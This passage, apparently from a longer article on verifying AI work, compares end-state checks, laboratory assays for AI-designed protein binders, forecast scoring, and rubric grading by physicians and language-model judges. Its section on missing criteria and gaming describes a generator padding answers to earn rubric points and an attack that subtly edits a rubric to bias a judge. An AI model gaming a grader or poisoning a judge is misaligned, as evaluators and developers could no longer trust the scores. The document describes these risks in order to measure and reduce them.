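Newer models have since replaced all four. The right-hand column reflects too few successes to rank the models, since 3.8% is four tasks and 1.9% is two. The checkpoint score separates them better, but like the share of tests passed in programming, it gives credit for unfinished work, and a half-finished workflow may be worth nothing to a business.

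Checkpoints also cover only what their author thought to check. If an agent created the right invoice and accidentally deleted another one, a check on the new invoice alone would pass. Tau-bench would catch the deletion because it compares the whole database, but in a larger application the same comparison would reject results over harmless differences, such as the wording of a note. The designer has to decide which differences matter, as someone writing a software test does.

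When an agent builds a web application from scratch, there may be no known database to inspect. *EvoWeb* has a second agent click through the application and report whether it behaves as expected. In an earlier benchmark, this method agreed with human annotators on 86% to 94% of tests. Even at the upper end, about one verdict in 17 differed from a person's, while a comparison of two identical databases always finds a match.

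### The three checks compared

All three checks can run automatically in an isolated environment, where a failed attempt does no harm. They differ mainly in what a verdict covers and how much human work goes into preparing it.

| | What is checked | What the check costs | What is left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether every step of the proof follows, for all the cases in the statement | Seconds to minutes for most proofs, and a very large machine for a few; people must review the statement, which can depend on thousands of lines of definitions | Whether the statement matches the question, and whether the written argument is sound |
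| Scored construction | Whether one object meets the conditions, and how good it is | Often less than a second, once someone has written an exact scoring program | Whether a better object exists, and how the generator would do on other problems |
| End state | Whether stored data matches the expected result | Little computing for the comparison, but each trial can take hundreds of steps, and people must build the environment and record the right outcome for every task | How the agent reached the result, what it told the user, and any data that the script doesn't read |

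## Fields where the check is an experiment or a judgement

A proof checker runs entirely on a computer, but someone who designs a new protein has to wait for a laboratory test, and a forecaster has to wait for the predicted event. For a medical answer or a financial report, there may be no event to wait for, so a person or a language model has to judge the work.

### Protein designs in the laboratory

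Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so a common design task is to invent a small protein, called a *binder*, that sticks to a given target. Laboratories test the design with an *assay*, a standard measurement. In one assay, surface plasmon resonance, technicians fix one protein to a sensor chip and wash the other over it. If the two stick together, the chip reflects light differently. Adaptyv, a company that runs these assays, measures how strongly a design binds by testing it with five concentrations of the target.

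The goal doesn't depend on any one solution, so nobody has to know the right answer beforehand. A design passes if it binds, even if it looks like no known binder.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes such a test. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The 10.9% therefore measures the whole system, as a coding score measures a model and its scaffold together. GPT-6.2's designs might have done worse without the filtering.

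The rate also depends on the targets. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 successes for the target IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. If Onava tested the same number of designs for each target, the success rates ranged from less than 2% to 28%. The standard error of the overall rate is 1.7 percentage points if the 322 designs are treated as independent, but 4.6 if the five targets are treated as the sample.

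The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026) compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The two figures come from separate experiments, and with a margin this wide they don't show which system is better. Results also depend heavily on the task. When the GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of existing antibody fragments, 128 of 182 designs (70%) bound.

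A pass means only that the design bound to its target in the assay. According to oaoage, tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. A protein that binds to everything it touches could pass an assay for one target and still be useless as a drug. This is like a coverage gap in software, where the code passes its tests but the tests don't check everything it needs to do.

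An assay can also fail to give a usable result. In August 2026, Anthropic published results for binders that Claude models had designed for 16 targets. One target protein clumped under the assay conditions, and neither of the two testing laboratories could get a usable measurement. Anthropic excluded the 120 designs for that target, leaving 1,320 designs for 15 targets. Counting the 120 as failures would have lowered the overall success rate by a twelfth, although nobody knows whether they work. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets. The targets came from Adaptyv's earlier public competitions and similar collections, so Claude may have seen published binders for some of them in training.

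### Choosing an experiment that is easy to read

Laboratory tests take much more time and money than running a program, so researchers often use a computer to predict the result first. On MotifBench, a set of protein-design problems scored by computer, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8%. According to 凤凰网, no laboratory has yet confirmed that result. Predictions help researchers decide what to test, but they can be wrong in ways that only an experiment would reveal.

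Researchers can also choose a task with a clear result. Scientific American quotes Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, as calling designing an optimal experiment a "hard-hard problem", because a solution is hard both to find and to check. For an earlier project, Jiao's team therefore chose a protein whose green glow gives a fast, clear signal. GPT-5 designed experiments for making the protein, and an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks ran them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a 40% reduction in production cost.

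The signal was clear, but The Decoder notes that all the results come from that one protein and one production system. When the team tried twelve other proteins, a common detection method found only six. A unit-conversion error in the code also filled a test plate with only glucose and ribose, so it produced no protein. Counting that plate as a failure of the recipe would have been a mistake, because the fault was in the harness.

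### Forecasts

A forecasting question such as "Will the central bank cut interest rates before July?" eventually gets a clear answer. But a forecast is usually a probability, and one event can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right. Researchers often grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

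Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The first forecaster is better, but the second gets the better score on 30% of the questions. The average difference in score is only 0.01, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.092. An evaluator would need about 660 independent questions, from (2.8 × 0.092 / 0.01)², to have an 80% chance of detecting the better forecaster at the 5% significance level. Ten questions about the same election may not be independent, because they may all depend on who wins.

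Asking a forecasting model the same question again doesn't help much. The evaluator can average out variation in the forecasts, but every forecast is scored against the same outcome because the event can't be rerun. If a question takes a year to resolve, the result may also come too late to be useful, because newer models may have replaced the one tested.

Evaluators can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking about past events, but the model may have learned those outcomes in training or may find them through a search tool. This is the same problem as contamination in coding benchmarks. Questions that resolve within days give quick results without this risk, but they provide little evidence of how well a model can forecast events years ahead.

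### Turning a judgement into a list of criteria

For much professional work, neither an experiment nor a later event will supply a verdict. Evaluators can ask an expert whether the work is good, or they can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that each get a yes or no. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the score as a weighted average:

```
score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)
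```

Here k is the number of criteria, w is the weight of each one, and c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a user with slightly high blood pressure asks what to do. The table scores two possible responses using the labels and weights from Gunjal and colleagues. A *pitfall* is a mistake, and its criterion gives credit for avoiding it.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Response A | Response B |
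|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends seeing a doctor | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Avoids giving a definite diagnosis | Pitfall | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Suggests changes to diet and exercise | Important | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to measure blood pressure at home | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | | 2.0 / 2.9 = **0.69** | 1.9 / 2.9 = **0.66** |

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a check with a single verifiable answer is a special case of scoring by weighted criteria, with one criterion of weight 1. A whole test suite counts as one such criterion, because a program passes only if it passes every test. If each test were a separate criterion of equal weight, the score would be the share of tests passed, which can be high even when the program hasn't fixed the bug.

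Rubrics bring back this problem of partial credit. Response B scores 0.66 although it omits the essential advice. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this by giving zero to any response that fails an essential criterion. Under that rule, Response B would score zero and A would keep its 0.69.

Grading responses against a list of criteria has some of the benefits of software tests. A reader can see which criteria a response failed, and evaluators can apply the same list to every response. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compute as Teacher* that a language model can answer a narrow question, such as whether a response recommends seeking professional advice, more consistently than it can judge whether the response is good.

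The main difference is that most criteria can't be run, so a person or a language model still has to read the response and decide whether, for example, "this sounds like hypertension" is a definite diagnosis. Yu and colleagues reduce the number of such decisions. If a criterion concerns a specific value, such as a time or a number, a language model only copies that value from the response, and an ordinary program compares it with the right answer. The model isn't given the right answer, so it can't copy that by mistake. A language-model judge still assesses criteria that require interpretation.

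### How often physicians agree

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, has 5,000 health conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote. GPT-4.1 decides whether each response meets each criterion. To check these decisions, OpenAI collected 60,896 grades from physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one response paired with one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases, most of which had only two graders.

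Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of their grades, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time. HealthBench therefore uses *macro-F1*, which scores a judge separately on met and unmet criteria and averages the two. An always-"met" judge would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 from a repeat on a sample of the data. GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as physicians' agreement with each other.

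The physicians are an uncertain standard, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 is nearly always right. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. If every item had one right answer and the physicians made mistakes independently and equally often, each would be right about 86% of the time. Their scores for a whole response differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. A rubric score for a single response is therefore rough, though averaging over many responses removes some of the error.

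Borgohain and Mariathas looked for causes of the disagreement. Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Missing information or unclear wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variation, so clearer tasks might help somewhat.

### Comparing professional work in GDPval

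*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a presentation. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Experts compared a model's work with a human professional's, without labels showing which was which, and judged which was better overall, with no fixed list of criteria.

Each comparison took an expert over an hour. For the main results, each model attempted 220 tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader was much cheaper, but the researchers do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

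They also left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably. Three of these were software development tasks that needed languages other than Python, the only language the grader could run.

### Checking 2,464 criteria in investment banking

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, tested automatic judges on longer and more specific rubrics. They used 24 investment-banking tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet, and one AI agent's attempt at each. The rubrics had 2,464 criteria, with a median of 104 per task. Two bankers graded every criterion separately, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, much more than the physicians did.

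One likely reason is that many of the criteria state the expected answer, such as a value within 5% of $102.1 billion. Checking such a criterion requires less judgement because the person who wrote it has already done the calculation.

Dücker and colleagues tried four judging systems, all using the model Gemini 3 Flash. They also tested the systems on 396 criteria for personal tasks, such as managing a calendar.

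| System | How it examines the work | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Opens the files and chooses its own checks | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Reads text extracted from the changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | Reads a record of the agent's actions | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Inspects the files in a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |

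Archipelago's error rate doubled on the personal tasks, so a judge that works well in one field needs to be checked again before it is used in another. Dücker and colleagues built Gandalf themselves, but they published the banking data so others can repeat that comparison.

Gandalf's error rate also varied by type of criterion. It was wrong on 4.8% of criteria about whether a particular figure was correct, 15.4% of those that required tracing a value between files or sheets, and 16.1% of those about visual presentation.

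### How the choice of judge changes the score

On the banking tasks, Gandalf wrongly accepted 13.8% of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8% of the met ones. These errors almost cancelled out. The human graders judged that the agents had met 66.3% of the criteria, and Gandalf's figure was 66.4%.

When Gandalf used GPT-6.1-Sol instead of Gemini 3 Flash, it marked only 2.7% of the unmet criteria as met, but it marked 16.3% of the met criteria as unmet. The same work would then appear to meet only 56.4% of the criteria. The two versions did not differ significantly on the study's main measure of accuracy, so an evaluator who looked only at that measure would miss the ten-point difference.

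Errors of this size also make it impractical to require every criterion to pass. If a judge wrongly rejected 6.8% of met criteria, independently of each other, perfect work with 104 criteria would pass all of them only about once in 1,500 attempts. Partial credit avoids this problem but also rewards unfinished work.

Unlike an ordinary test suite, a rubric can also cost more to apply than the work cost to produce. Producing the 24 attempts cost $14.36 in model fees. Grading them once cost $9.81 with Gandalf and $80.92 with AutoRubric, which sent the full record of the agent's actions to the model again for every criterion.

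### Rubrics for code patches

Rubrics can also supplement tests in programming. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, used them to choose among patches for SWE-bench Verified without running the code:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project and wrote a rubric for the issue. It could not see the hidden tests or the gold patch.
2. The criteria covered four areas: whether the changes were small and in the right place, whether they met the issue's requirements, whether they avoided cheating and needless disruption, and whether the code was likely to run correctly.
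3. Each criterion got a weight from 1 to 3.
4. GPT-5 graded 16 patches for each issue, and the system picked the one with the highest score.

This method picked a Qwen3-Coder patch that passed the official tests on 54.2% of the tasks. A random choice succeeded on 39.6%, and a perfect choice, made with the official tests themselves, would have succeeded on 65.6%. The success rate fell to 49.0% when Claude wrote tests instead of a rubric.

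The official tests can miss faults that a rubric catches. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, often because they identified a cause the patch hadn't fixed or a special case it had missed. Of the 46% it classified as not useful, some required a particular fix that the issue didn't call for, as an overly strict test does, and others repeated another criterion or contradicted the issue. Even the human-written gold patches sometimes lost points because the rubric was too specific about where the changes should be.

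The 54% and 46% figures come from a language model's judgements, and GPT-5 had also graded the patches. They still suggest that a low rubric score on a passing patch is a good reason for a person to review it, but a poor reason to reject it automatically.

### Missing criteria and gaming

A rubric has a coverage gap when it leaves out something that matters. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes an experiment on 1,147 difficult pairs of responses. Replacing rubrics written by language models with ones written by people improved the judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The models' rubrics tended to cover format and length but miss unstated requirements, such as whether a plan was feasible or safe.

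A bad rubric can be worse than none. In another experiment in the survey, GPT-4o chose the better of two responses 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with a carelessly generated one.

A generator can game a rubric by including whatever earns points. In the blood-pressure example, a standard paragraph that used nothing the user had said would score 2.6 out of 2.9, or 0.90, if it recommended seeing a doctor, eating less salt and exercising more, and said that it was not a diagnosis. Yu and colleagues report that using ordinary programs where possible, and hiding the right answers from the language model, significantly reduced the undeserved passes that a generator could exploit in training.

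Someone can also tamper with the rubric, much as a generator might alter a test. The survey cites an attack in which small, natural-looking edits to a rubric reduced a judge's accuracy in a chosen subject by up to 27.9%. The judge's results on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so the usual checks would not have revealed the change. If developers trained a new model on that judge's verdicts, the model could learn the bias and keep it even after they corrected the rubric.

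### Do rubrics make professional work testable?

Supporters argue that rubrics extend automatic evaluation to most professional work, because experts can usually name some things good work must contain. The banking results support this. No ordinary test suite could grade those reports, yet the best system matched the human verdict on more than 90% of the criteria.

Training experiments also give some support. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small Qwen model in several ways and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

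| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A single grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A grade from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric by a language model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| A rubric by a language model with reference answers | 35.9% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

Breaking the judgement into criteria helped even when no expert had supplied an answer. But HealthBench uses rubrics, so it may favour models trained with them. In a separate comparison, a judge that read the rubric and then gave one overall grade produced the best results. The weighted formula did less well, which suggests that choosing the criteria and combining them are separate problems.

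The opposing view is that a rubric only shifts the judgement to the people who write and read the criteria. The same table offers some evidence for this, because reference answers improved the rubrics by almost four points. The banking criteria were easy to check partly because experts had already worked out many of the answers. Physicians reading the same HealthBench criterion still disagreed on more than a fifth of the cases.

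Software tests also depend on someone's judgement about what to check, but a computer can then run them without interpreting anything. A rubric takes judgement both to write and to apply. It can still save a lot of work, because experts can write it once and evaluators can use it for thousands of attempts. Rubrics work better for criteria such as whether a figure is correct than for criteria such as whether a presentation looks professional.

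Sometimes the criteria capture little of the work's quality. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a study of legal work in which rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150 with the true quality ranking, while direct comparisons between pairs of documents reached 0.908. Checking whether judges agreed on each criterion would not have revealed this failure, because judges can agree completely about criteria that have little to do with quality. Finding it takes an independent judgement of the same work, like METR's review of patches that passed their tests.
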